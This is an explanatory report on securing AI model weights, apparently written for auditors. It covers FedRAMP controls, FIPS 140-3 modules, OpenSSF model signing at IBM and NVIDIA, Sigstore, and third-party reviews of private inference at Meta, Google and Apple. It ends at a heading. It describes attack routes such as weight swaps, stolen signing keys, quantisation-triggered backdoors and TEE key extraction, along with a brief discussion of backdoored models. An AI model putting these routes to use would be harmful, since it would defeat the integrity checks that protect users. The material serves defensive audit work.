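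Anthropic's FedRAMP High authorisation belongs to Palantir, a contractor whose FedStart programme lets other companies place their products inside its authorised environment. Palantir announced in April 2025 that Anthropic was joining the programme. FedRAMP's Marketplace entry, *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, dates the certification to 19 November 2024, so Palantir had it before Claude was added. The entry's 6 authorisations and 23 reuses are for Palantir's whole package and don't show how many agencies use Claude. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) names Schellman as the independent assessor, the same firm that issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

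Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, while AI models are "software components" that run inside them. A customer who reads that "Claude is FedRAMP High" should ask which service the claim refers to, because the same model has no FedRAMP authorisation when used through Anthropic's own API.

OpenAI applied for FedRAMP authorisation in its own name. It announced the Moderate authorisation on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), although FedRAMP lists the offering as certified from 9 January. The earlier date may refer to a Low authorisation, since OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists both levels. Government customers get separate versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. The government API has its own endpoint, so a business that uses the ordinary API is not using the authorised service.

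### The controls on keys and signatures

NIST sorts its controls into Low, Moderate and High baselines, and FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines add more controls. Five controls apply most directly to key custody and weight signing.

| Control | What the provider must do | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| SC-12, key management | Create, distribute, store, control access to and destroy keys according to stated requirements | Low, Moderate, High |
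| SC-13, cryptographic protection | Decide where it needs cryptography and use the required kind | Low, Moderate, High |
| SI-7, integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to chosen software, firmware and information, and respond to them | Moderate, High |
| CM-14, signed components | Block installation of chosen software and firmware unless an approved certificate has signed it | None of NIST's; FedRAMP adds it at High |
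| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Require two people's approval for chosen commands or actions | None |

NIST leaves blanks in its controls for organisations to fill in. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* fills many of them for providers but gives no values for SC-12, the key-management control, so each provider writes its own requirements and the assessor measures it against those. For example, a provider that commits to replacing a key every five years can pass by doing so.

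CM-14 similarly lets the provider specify which software and firmware need signatures. If weights count as software components, as Anthropic's description suggests, a provider could include them, but the control does not require it. FedRAMP also accepts hashes or self-signed certificates where proper signatures are unavailable. A hash catches a corrupted file, but an attacker who can replace both the file and its reference hash will pass the check. A self-signed certificate shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the file, but the recipient has to find out some other way whose key it was.

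SI-7 fits weights better because it covers information as well as software. A provider at Moderate or High could record the hash of each approved model and check the weights against it whenever a server loads them. This would detect an insider who swaps in altered weights, unless the insider could also edit the list of hashes.

AC-3(2), the control that corresponds to two-party authorisation, is not in any baseline. A provider can therefore reach FedRAMP High even if a single administrator is technically able to edit a KMS policy and give himself permission to decrypt. High requires separation of duties and approval of changes, but an intruder with a stolen account can ignore any approval rule that software does not enforce.

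### How an assessor checks SC-12

NIST's companion to the catalogue, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining documents and records, interviewing staff, and testing the system. For SC-12, the assessor must determine whether the provider both establishes and manages its keys according to its stated requirements.

Suppose a provider keeps $K_m$ in a KMS backed by an HSM. The assessor starts with the key-management procedure, the system's design documents, the configuration settings and the logs. She might find rules that the provider must replace $K_m$ every year and that only two named custodians may administer the HSM. She then looks for the last replacement in the log and compares the HSM's list of accounts with the two names.

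Next, the assessor interviews the administrators and the custodians. Open questions work best. If she asks a custodian to describe the last key replacement from memory before showing him the procedure, she may learn that he did it alone on a weekend because the second custodian was ill. She can also ask what happens when a custodian leaves and who can restore the key from its backup.

The assessor then tests the mechanisms. She can ask an engineer who lacks decryption permission to request a decryption, and confirm that the KMS denies the request and logs it. She can also have a custodian try to export a test key from the HSM in readable form, or schedule a test key for destruction and check whether anyone gets an alert.

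The assessor decides how thorough to be. SP 800-53A describes basic, focused and comprehensive versions of each assessment method, and a basic interview about keys could be a short conversation with one administrator. Two assessors can therefore both mark SC-12 as satisfied after doing very different amounts of work. An agency would have to read the assessment plan and report to find out how much was done.

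Under Rev5, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation normally accredits assessors against ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, and FedRAMP's own requirements. FedRAMP then recognises them. An assessor may not judge a system it helped the provider prepare, but the provider still chooses and pays the assessor, as in a SOC 2 examination.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

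SC-13 leads to a different kind of check, on the cryptographic product itself. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs cryptographic operations, such as an HSM, a chip or a software library.

The vendor draws a boundary around the module and documents everything inside it. A laboratory then tests the module against the standard. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) describes these laboratories as independent and accredited by NVLAP, NIST's laboratory accreditation programme. NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate.

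The standard has four security levels. Level 1 requires correct algorithms and self-tests but little physical protection, so an ordinary software library can meet it. For example, enQase obtained certificate 5346 at this level for a software module tested by the laboratory DEKRA (enQase, 2026). Level 2 also requires seals or other features that reveal tampering, and the module must check an operator's role. Level 3 requires stronger protection against tampering, and the module must authenticate each operator's identity. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports a certificate at this level, number 5450, for Thales's Luna T7 module. A Level 4 module must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers can use to make a chip leak its secrets.

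A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers much less than buyers tend to assume. The 808bits blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists what the certificate does not cover: the application that calls the module, the access controls around it, the key-management policy, the people who hold the operator cards, and the ceremony that put the first keys inside. The certificate also applies only to an exact firmware version in a particular configuration. The post cites a sales engineer at a large HSM vendor who said that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled devices switch FIPS mode off. That is one salesperson's estimate, but it is a good reason for an assessor to check the setting.

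Validation also does not rule out mistakes inside the module's boundary. Some validated products contained the ROCA flaw, which made it practical to compute some private keys from the public keys alone. Laboratories check that a module implements approved algorithms correctly and meets the design requirements, but they can miss a subtle error in how it generates keys.

A certificate applies to an exact version of a module, so when a vendor fixes a security hole, the repaired module is not quite the one the laboratory tested. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) therefore accepts an "update stream", the patched successors of a validated module, but not any new algorithms that a patch introduces. This is sensible, since the alternative is to keep running software with a known hole while its replacement waits for a certificate. But a provider can then comply using code that no laboratory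 has examined.

Under the same rules, Class B providers *may* use validated modules, Class C providers *should*, and Class D providers *must*. All three have to document which modules they use. The obligation for Claude for Government is therefore stronger than the one for OpenAI's authorised products, though OpenAI might use validated modules anyway. The rules apply only where cryptography protects federal customer data, so they do not require a validated module for encrypting or signing weights as such.

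### FIPS 140-2 certificates after September 2026

FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2, and NIST stopped accepting applications for new certificates under the old standard in September 2021. NIST allowed agencies to use the remaining FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which it would move their certificates to a "historical" list. Existing systems may keep using historical modules, subject to each agency's requirements. Once an HSM's certificate is on that list, the provider can no longer present it as current, though the move is not evidence that the HSM has become less secure.

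Many vendors had no replacement ready. In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. FedRAMP lets providers switch to a module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on one whose certificate is historical, or move early to a new version that is still awaiting validation. It wants providers to track either of the last two options as an open vulnerability, and declines to recommend one over the other. An auditor who finds an HSM with a historical certificate in 2027 should therefore look for the matching entry in the provider's list of open risks.

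The wait for validation can be long. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers in version 3.5, released in April 2025. That version received its certificate about 19 months later, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). By December 2026, Hurst had collected 854 FIPS 140-3 records, 23 of which covered at least one of NIST's two main post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Only six of those 23 were for HSMs. If Hurst's collection is complete, a developer that wants to sign its weights with ML-DSA inside a validated HSM has at most those six to choose from.

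### A validated HSM with a shared password

Suppose a developer buys an HSM with a Luna T7 inside and uses it to hold $K_m$. An engineer sets up the administrator account with a strong password. Before going on holiday, she gives the password to two colleagues in case something breaks, and nobody changes it when she returns. A few months later, one of the colleagues leaves the company.

The HSM still runs the validated firmware in the validated configuration, its algorithms are correct, and it resists tampering as well as before, so Certificate 5450 remains accurate. But three people can act as the administrator, one of them no longer works there, and the log attributes everything they do to a single account.

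Level 3 authentication does not prevent people from sharing a password, because the HSM checks only what an operator presents and cannot distinguish three people who use the same password. On many HSMs, an administrator cannot use the stored keys directly but can create accounts, change settings or erase keys. That is enough to cause an outage and may be enough to arrange access to the keys. If the developer has a two-party rule, it also fails when one person knows both passwords.

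A FedRAMP assessment has a reasonable chance of catching a shared HSM administrator login, mostly through controls other than SC-12. IA-2 requires the provider to identify each user uniquely, and IA-5 requires it to change a group account's password when someone leaves the group. The documents probably won't reveal the sharing, since they name one administrator. The assessor is more likely to discover it by asking who looks after the HSM when she is away, or by comparing the login records with her holidays. Individual accounts, or requiring any three of five smart cards, would make casual sharing harder, though people can also lend cards.

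### How 20x changes the evidence

A Rev5 provider writes a long security plan that explains how it meets each control, and an assessor checks the plan against the system. Under 20x, the provider works from Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a result. In the 20x pilot, one indicator called for automated management and regular rotation of keys and certificates, and another called for cryptographic checks on the integrity of resources. Providers largely define and justify their own methods, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, and they supply much of the evidence in machine-readable form. FedRAMP expects them to update their packages automatically as changes occur.

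Automated checks could improve the auditing of key custody. A program can read the complete KMS policy every hour and report anyone not on the approved list. It can check all 4,000 access grants in a year, where an accountant might sample 25. If it runs often enough, it would also detect a policy edit that lasted only one afternoon, which an annual assessment could easily miss.

The program's value depends on its design, though, and the provider designs it. A check that every key is less than a year old would pass even if every engineer could use those keys or the inventory left out half of them. The assessor's most useful work is to find out what the checks do not cover and to break a setting on purpose to see whether the program detects it. Automation would not detect the shared HSM password either, because the account list would show one authorised administrator with a strong password,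 so somebody still has to talk to the staff.

### Stored weights and training systems

FedRAMP's Minimum Assessment Scope rule determines what an assessor looks at. It requires the provider to identify the information resources likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Model weights belong to the developer, so they are not part of the customer data that the rule is meant to protect.

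The servers that run an authorised model are clearly in scope because they handle agencies' questions. The access, logging and network controls around those servers also help protect the copy of the weights stored there. But stealing the weights does not necessarily expose government data, so an assessor could examine the whole service without evaluating the risk of weight theft.

Training systems will usually fall outside the authorisation boundary. Anthropic does not train on conversations from Claude for Government by default, so a training cluster would normally hold no government data. At least part of the path from training to deployment arguably belongs inside, because someone who alters a model there could change the answers an agency receives or make the model mishandle the agency's files. A provider could include the system that delivers finished weights into the authorised environment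 and still leave out the training cluster. In that case, a signature that servers check before loading the weights would protect them as they move from the cluster into that environment, as long as the signing key is also in scope.

Claude for Government runs in an isolated environment at Palantir, while Claude Enterprise runs on Anthropic's commercial infrastructure. An assessment of Palantir's environment does not establish how Anthropic stores its master copies of the weights or who holds the keys to them. OpenAI holds its FedRAMP authorisation in its own name, so the authorisation boundary could in principle include more of the company's systems. OpenAI directs agencies to its trust portal for the assessment scope and supporting evidence, and an agency concerned about the weights can check there whether the scope includes the storage system, the KMS and the signing service.

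## Signed model releases from IBM and NVIDIA

IBM and NVIDIA sign models that anyone can download, so an outsider can check the signatures without a trust portal or a confidentiality agreement. Both companies use OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

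### How OMS works

A model is usually a folder that holds the weights, some configuration files and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. The signing program computes a hash of every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path next to its hash:

$$M = \{(\text{path}_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (\text{path}_n, H(f_n))\}$$

The program then signs the manifest with the developer's private key, $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, M)$, and saves the manifest, the signature and the matching public key or certificate in one separate file. The developer publishes this detached signature next to the model without having to change any of the model's files.

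A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. The user also has to check that the signer is the one they expected, which the software can't do unless they supply a name, key or certificate. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) says that users choose which identities to trust before they validate anything.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if developers signed each file separately, an attacker could combine correctly signed weights from one release with a correctly signed configuration from another. If developers hashed the whole folder as a single block, they would have to read hundreds of gigabytes again after a one-line change. With a manifest, they still need a new signature after every change but can reuse the hashes of unchanged files.

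Suppose a developer signs a model with three files: `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and `weights.safetensors`. The table shows what happens when a user verifies four different downloads.

| What the user downloads | Files match the manifest? | Signature valid? | Expected signer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| The same files with one weight changed | No, one hash differs | Yes | Yes | Reject |
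| The original files plus `loader.py` | No, one file is not listed | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Changed weights with a new manifest, signed by a stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Reject, if the user checks the signer |

The added file matters because some models include code that runs when a user loads the model. The verification tool can also skip chosen paths, so an extra file there would go unnoticed.

Red Hat's demonstration unintentionally illustrates the last row, in which all the cryptography works. It downloads IBM's Granite 3.2 model, signs it with an ordinary user's account and successfully verifies it against that account, although IBM had no part in the signature. The demonstration then deletes the configuration file, and verification fails with a "signature mismatch".

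### Where the signing key lives

OMS works with several kinds of key, and the choice determines whom the user has to trust.

A developer can create a signing key inside an HSM and use it for years. The signing program requests signatures from the HSM through a standard interface called PKCS#11. The user needs to get the public key from a trustworthy source. An auditor can examine the signing key much as she would a master key that is used once a year, but she should also find out which machines can request signatures. She can then compare the HSM's log with the developer's list of releases. If the developer published 40 models, it should be able to explain every log entry beyond the 40th.

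A company certificate adds a certificate authority, a business such as DigiCert that checks a company's identity and links its name to a public key. The private key can stay in the same HSM, so the auditor still has all the same work to do, and must also find out who can order certificates in the company's name and how the company would revoke one. Users no longer need the developer's key in advance, but they now rely on the certificate authority to have checked the right company.

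Sigstore, a free set of services for signing software, offers a "keyless" method. There is a key, but the signer needs it only briefly:

1. The signer logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or her company's own login service, and receives a token that confirms her identity.
2. Her computer creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
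3. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that is valid for a short time, and records it in a transparency log, a public record that its operators can only add to.
4. She signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second transparency log, which returns a signed timestamp.

The timestamp lets someone verify the model years later, because it shows that the signer used the certificate before it expired. Google recommends this method as the default for models, partly because most developers would rather not manage and rotate keys.

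According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a keyless signature guarantees that the signer logged in with a particular identity at a particular time, but not that this person should have had access to the account or should have signed that model. Sigstore recommends a second login factor, such as a hardware security key, but it can't check through the login protocol whether an account uses one. An auditor therefore has to examine the account settings at the company.

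| Method | What the user must trust | What the auditor should inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in an HSM | The source of the public key, and everyone who can use the private key | The ceremony, HSM settings, signing permissions and the full signing log |
| Company certificate | The certificate authority as well as the company's key custody | The same, plus certificate orders, renewal and revocation |
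| Sigstore keyless | The signer's account, the identity provider and Sigstore's services | Login rules, who can use the account, what the build system can sign, and who watches the logs |

### Sigstore's logs and root of trust

The keyless method removes a signing key that an attacker could steal from the developer, but it gives the attacker other targets. An attacker who takes over one account can sign whatever users trust that account to sign, and one who takes over the identity provider can do so for every account it covers. Control of Fulcio would let an attacker obtain a certificate in anyone's name, and control of Rekor would let an attacker make an expired certificate look as if it had been used before it expired.

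The logs are meant to expose this kind of misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The log can't stop him from signing, but it leaves a public entry that the company can find if someone monitors the log. Sigstore provides a free program for this, rekor-monitor, which OpenSSF has paid the security firm Trail of Bits to improve.

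According to Sigstore's documentation, the monitor can search for identities in only one type of Rekor entry. OMS signatures probably use another type, so a company relying on the monitor might never get an alert. Fulcio's log is safer to search because it contains every certificate, regardless of what the signer used it for. An auditor can test the monitoring by having someone sign a harmless file with the company's identity, without warning the security team, and seeing whether anyone notices.

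Users also need to know that they have the right keys for Fulcio and Rekor. Sigstore distributes these through its root of trust, a signed list of its services' keys. Sigstore's administrators created the keys that sign this list in a live-streamed ceremony. Beforehand, CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) described a plan for five people from different organisations and regions to create keys on physical tokens and publish the public keys while viewers checked them. Sigstore normally requires three of the five to sign any change to the list.

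Suppose each keyholder independently has a 1% chance of losing control of their key to the same attacker. The chance that the attacker gets at least three is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{5-k} \approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000. A single key would have given him a 1% chance. The same calculation applies to accidents, because if three keyholders lose their tokens, the remaining two can't approve a replacement. Independence is a strong assumption, however. A flaw in the model of token they all use could expose all five keys together.

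Outsiders can inspect this ceremony, unlike almost all key ceremonies at AI developers. The recording doesn't show how each keyholder has looked after the token since. An attacker who obtained three keys could impersonate all of Sigstore's services, and its administrators could not recover without regaining control of the root.

### IBM's Granite models

IBM has used two of these methods for Granite, its family of open models. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, users of Granite 4.2 and earlier verify a keyless signature from the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com, with IBM's login service as the identity provider. From Granite 5.0, IBM signs with a certificate that leads back to a DigiCert root. An earlier version of IBM's instructions covered only the keyless method, and IBM gives no reason for the change in either version.

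The new method does not depend on the security of one login account. But under the old method, anyone could search Sigstore's logs for that account and compare the results with IBM's published models. OMS does not require a log entry for a signature made with a company certificate, so an extra signature by an insider could now go unnoticed outside IBM.

The new instructions also leave the user to confirm that the signature is IBM's. The verification command checks that the certificate leads back to DigiCert's root, but other DigiCert customers' certificates can lead there too. To connect the signature with IBM, the user must compare three 64-character fingerprints on the screen with those on IBM's website. A hurried user might see the word "succeeded" and skip this comparison, which a careful company would script.

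A user who does everything correctly can establish without IBM's help that the files match what the signer signed, and that the signer used IBM's account or a certificate whose fingerprint IBM publishes. She can't find out who inside IBM could use Granite.Preview@ibm.com, which looks like a shared address, or whether a second person approved each signature. For the newer models, IBM has not said in its instructions where it keeps the private key. IBM still calls model signing "experimental" and warns that changes may break existing checks.

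Granite also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Schellman issued after an audit that took less than three months and found no nonconformities. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist list digital signatures among the measures that go "beyond certification requirements". According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, the audit covered training, testing and data governance. Schellman may have examined the signing process, but the certificate is not evidence that it did.

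### NVIDIA's NGC catalogue

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. NVIDIA's security white paper says only that the company has "started signing" models and hopes to cover all of them eventually, but it may be out of date. Users can check whether a model has a signed version with the catalogue's command-line tool.

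NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so the signature protects a model on its way to the user but not between training and signing. OpenSSF recommends signing during training instead and checking the signature at each later use, which would reveal an alteration in between.

The timing matters even more when a company signs another company's model. NVIDIA's announcement shows a "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The badge is evidence that NVIDIA published that copy, but it can't establish that NVIDIA received the files from Meta unaltered. To check this, a user would need hashes or a signature from Meta, and those would not match if NVIDIA had converted the files to another format.

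NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NGC. The instructions don't include a certificate fingerprint from another source, so an attacker who controlled NGC's servers could replace all three files with a matching set and verification would still succeed. A user can reduce this risk by saving the certificate from the first download and investigating if it later changes.

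NVIDIA also packages models in ready-to-run containers called NIMs. These automatically compare downloaded files with stored checksums, but users have to verify signatures manually. They have to find a 64-character profile number, look up the matching catalogue version, download the files again and verify this second copy. The container may still be running the first copy, so users benefit from the signature only if they verify the container's own files or make the container load the copy they verified.

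NVIDIA has published little about its custody of the signing key. In its documents, NVIDIA explains how to get the public certificate, but not whether the private key is in an HSM, how many people can use it or who approves a release. It also doesn't explain how a user would learn that it had revoked the certificate.

### Outside audits of the signing systems

There appears to be no public outside audit of IBM's or NVIDIA's model-signing operations, or of the OMS software. Either company may have commissioned one privately.

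Two components that OMS builds on have had public reviews. The security firm Include Security examined Sigstore in early 2022, in a project arranged by the non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. Montazery (2022), in *Results of Sigstore and slf4j Security Audits*, reported one high-risk flaw, which Sigstore's developers fixed. Include Security's *OSTIF 2022 Q1 Sigstore Report* (2022) shows that an attacker could have used a malicious entry to put the Rekor log out of service, which is less serious than being able to forge signatures. The two low-risk findings concerned a login secret passed on the command line and a way around login checks on shared machines.

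The whole 22-page report is public, although its pages are still marked "Privileged and Confidential". Include Security did this work about three years before version 1.0 of the model-signing software came out in April 2025, so the report is weak evidence about how that software behaves.

OMS writes its manifest in a format from another project, in-toto. In-toto's *Security Audit '23* reports eight issues in that project's code and design and describes the code's quality as very good. The audit did not cover the OMS code that chooses which files in a model folder to hash. A mistake in that code could leave a file out of the manifest even if in-toto and Sigstore worked perfectly. A reviewer might start with ignored paths and symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. NVIDIA's verification command explicitly allows symbolic links.

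### What a valid signature leaves open

Google argues that users can trust a model if its developer signs it during training and everyone checks the signature before each use, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". That is a large assumption, because the signature is still valid if the developer unknowingly signs a model trained on poisoned data, or if a malicious developer signs a model with a deliberate backdoor.

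Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* why outsiders can't check model weights the way they can check software with open source code and a reproducible build. Nobody can rule out a backdoor by reading billions of numbers, and training twice with the same code and data can produce different weights. Their prototype, AICert, uses a security chip to record which code and data went into a model and which weights came out. It covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and it doesn't detect poisoned data. No third party had audited it when they published.

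A thief who can use the signing key can produce valid signatures. The signing methods differ in how easily the developer can recover afterwards. If the thief sent requests to an HSM without extracting the key, its log should list everything he signed. If he copied the key from a file, no such list exists, and the developer may have to withdraw every signature made since the earliest date the key could have been stolen. Users then need a reliable timestamp to tell older signatures from new ones that the thief has backdated. With Sigstore, the developer can look up every certificate that Fulcio issued to the stolen account, as long as the thief hasn't also compromised the logs.

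Even without a signing key, an attacker can offer an old Granite model under a new model's name, together with IBM's genuine signature for the old one. IBM's verification commands check the files and the signer, but they don't take the expected model name or version as input. If the old model has a known weakness, a user could run it after a successful check. To detect the swap, the user needs to get the expected hash or signature file from a source the attacker doesn't control.

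Many users will never verify a model's signature. IBM counts more than 30 million Granite downloads, but neither IBM nor NVIDIA appears to have published how many users check signatures. An attacker can exploit this by deleting the signature file, since most loading software accepts unsigned models. Signatures protect users much better when a company's servers reject any model not signed by an approved signer. The company's auditor can test this by trying to load an unsigned model.

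Quantisation causes a different problem. It stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight and about 35 GB at four bits. The conversion changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches, even if the person who did it was honest and careful. That person can sign the new copy, but then the user has to trust them as well as the original developer.

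### A proposed chain of signatures

In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a signed record that would link a quantised model to its source. It would contain the hashes of both versions and a measure of how much the weights in each layer had changed. A user could then reject a copy with suspiciously large changes in some layers.

This would catch crude tampering but could miss the attack Sharif worries about, in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation. Suppose the conversion rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. Every value between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so an attacker can choose values in that range that hide the bad behaviour until the weights are rounded. No weight moves by more than 0.05, the same limit as in an honest conversion. Sharif cites research in which an attack on quantised models succeeded 88.7% of the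 time and passed standard security checks.

The quantisation record is part of a longer chain of signed records. The developer would sign a fingerprint of the training data, then the weights, any quantised version and each deployment on a server. The server would then sign every answer it gives a user. Each record would include the hash of the previous one or refer back to it, so an investigator could trace an answer back to the training data.

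The proposal has more detailed rules for key custody than anything IBM or NVIDIA has published about signing models. A provider would keep a root key for years in an HSM validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. That key would sign model-signing keys, which last for months. Each server would have its own key for signing answers, replaced at least monthly, which limits the damage if a server key is stolen. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who stole the root key could forge the whole chain.

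Signed answers would be most useful to customers of closed models, who never receive the weights. Sharif mentions providers that quietly substitute a cheaper model, and says no production system signs its answers in a way that links them to a particular model and its training data. But the provider controls the server's key, and could attach the better model's hash to the cheaper model's answers before signing them. The customer can't recompute that hash without the weights. Sharif also includes remote attestation from the server, which would help only if it covered both the program that loads the model and the one that signs the answers.

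The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. The "Standards Track" label in its header reflects Sharif's intention and doesn't mean the IETF has approved it. This version expired on 2 October 2026. An auditor can borrow ideas from it but should not treat it as a standard that developers must meet.

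### Who signs models so far

The best public evidence that developers use OMS comes from IBM and NVIDIA, because anyone can download and check their signatures. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, also reported that Google was working on a prototype. Many more companies contributed to OMS, but that doesn't show that they sign their own models.

Much less evidence is available for closed models. A developer could use OMS to protect weights as they move from the training cluster to its servers, and customers would have no way of knowing. Aguirre and Millet point out that customers can't even tell whether the model answering them is the one an auditor examined.

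A developer that keeps its weights private could still publish a signed manifest, because the hashes in it don't reveal the weights. An auditor with access to the servers could later compare the production files with that manifest. Customers would still depend on the auditor for the comparison, but the developer couldn't change which files it claimed to have approved without leaving two conflicting signed manifests.

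## Outside reviews of private inference at Apple, Google and Meta

In private inference, an AI model processes a user's data on a server built so that the company operating it can't read the data. For example, WhatsApp can send a long group chat to a model in one of Meta's data centres and get back a summary, and the design has to keep even Meta's own engineers from reading the chat. Meta's system is called Private Processing, Apple's is Private Cloud Compute, and Google's is Private AI Compute.

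Customers of closed models usually can't tell what software is answering them, and private inference uses remote attestation to address part of this problem.

### Who signs what

A WhatsApp server runs inside a trusted execution environment on an AMD processor. It creates a key pair, $sk_s$ and $pk_s$, and the processor hashes the server's software to get a measurement $m$. The phone sends a random number $n$. In simplified form, the processor then signs

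$$a = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{chip},\ m,\ H(pk_s, n))$$

with a key that only this processor should have. The phone checks that the signature leads back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks that $n$ is the number it just sent, and that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed a proof that $m$ is in a public log of approved software. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the messages. If they all succeed, it sets up an encrypted connection that only the holder of $sk_s$ can complete. The first server then makes similar checks on two others, one that writes the summary and one that checks it against Meta's standards.

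| Statement | Who signs it |
|---|---|
| This processor is genuine and has this patch level | AMD |
| This processor is running software $m$, which holds the key $pk_s$ | The processor |
| The measurement $m$ is in the public log | Cloudflare |
| This graphics processor is genuine and runs approved firmware | The graphics processor, with a certificate from NVIDIA |

Google's phones rely on Google for more of the checking. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's review of the system. The phone's software contains a fixed public key, and the matching private key is in Keystore, an internal Google service that works like a KMS. When a request arrives, the receiving server sends its remote attestation to Borg Prime, which manages every task on Google's network. If Borg Prime accepts the attestation, it signs a temporary token, and Keystore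 decrypts for any server that presents a valid one. The private key never leaves Keystore, so this is a stricter version of the key release described in the first section. But anyone who could make Borg Prime sign a false token could get Keystore to decrypt for unapproved software.

According to Apple (2026), each server must pass five checks before an offline certificate authority signs its certificate at a key ceremony. Apple's devices then send requests only to servers whose software measurements are in Apple's transparency log.

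### The reviews

| System | Reviewer | Work | What the company or reviewer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Trail of Bits | 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, then 5 engineer-days checking fixes | A full report with 28 findings |
| Meta | NCC Group | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 | A full report with 21 findings |
| Google | NCC Group | 100 person-days, starting in April 2025 | A 26-page overview; Google received more detailed private reports |
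| Apple | Ernst & Young | Examination of controls over the year to April 2026 | A SOC 3 audit report, without a list of tests |

The most informative of these is the Trail of Bits report, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. Meta gave the six consultants its source code, its documentation and access to deployed machines. They assumed that the attackers could be Meta's own staff with physical access to the servers, though they did not attempt any physical attacks themselves. They found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or kept it afterwards. They also rated eight problems as high severity:

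| Problem | What an attacker could have done | Status after fixes |
|---|---|---|
| The phone couldn't tell whether an attestation was recent | Used one stolen server key indefinitely | Resolved |
| The phone didn't verify the processor's patch level | Passed off vulnerable firmware as up to date | Resolved |
| The phone accepted any AMD processor | Used a key extracted from a processor elsewhere | Partially resolved |
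| A settings file was outside the measurement | Run a malicious program inside the protected environment | Resolved |
| Hardware description tables were outside the measurement | Read and changed protected memory | Resolved |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the software from source | Hidden a backdoor in it | Partially resolved |
| The phone accepted entries from any of Meta's logs | Used software from an unmonitored test log | Resolved |
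| Servers didn't verify the graphics processors | Copied data through a fake one | Resolved |

Each of these is a gap between what someone signed and what the phone treated the signature as proving, not a flaw in the signature mathematics. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says the eight problems "could have enabled attackers to bypass the system's privacy guarantees".

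The first problem, as Hess and colleagues describe it, is that engineers could buy an AMD processor, run Meta's genuine software on it and use a malicious memory device to extract the secret key $sk_s$. They could then put their own machine on Meta's network, where it would impersonate the real server and record users' messages. They would need to break only one processor, once, and could do so in private. Meta fixed this by including the phone's random number $n$ in each attestation.

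The third problem made such an attack even easier, because keys from broken AMD processors were already available online and AMD still issued certificates for them. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each approved processor's certificate in a Cloudflare log, and considers this sufficient. Hess and colleagues call it a partial fix. Meta records the processor it finds when it first enrols a machine, so it can detect a later swap but can't rule out earlier tampering.

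Meta's engineers had been compiling the server's startup program by hand, so one of them could have added a backdoor by making it compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious file that matches 4 bytes takes about $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, while matching all 32 would take about $2^{256}$. The altered program would have behaved normally in tests and entered the public log as an approved version. Meta has since automated and recorded its builds, but outsiders still can't reproduce them in full.

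A design review isn't enough on its own. In Meta's design documents, one of the servers verified attestations from the NVIDIA graphics processors, but Hess and colleagues found that the deployed system neither generated nor verified any.

### How Meta checked its model files

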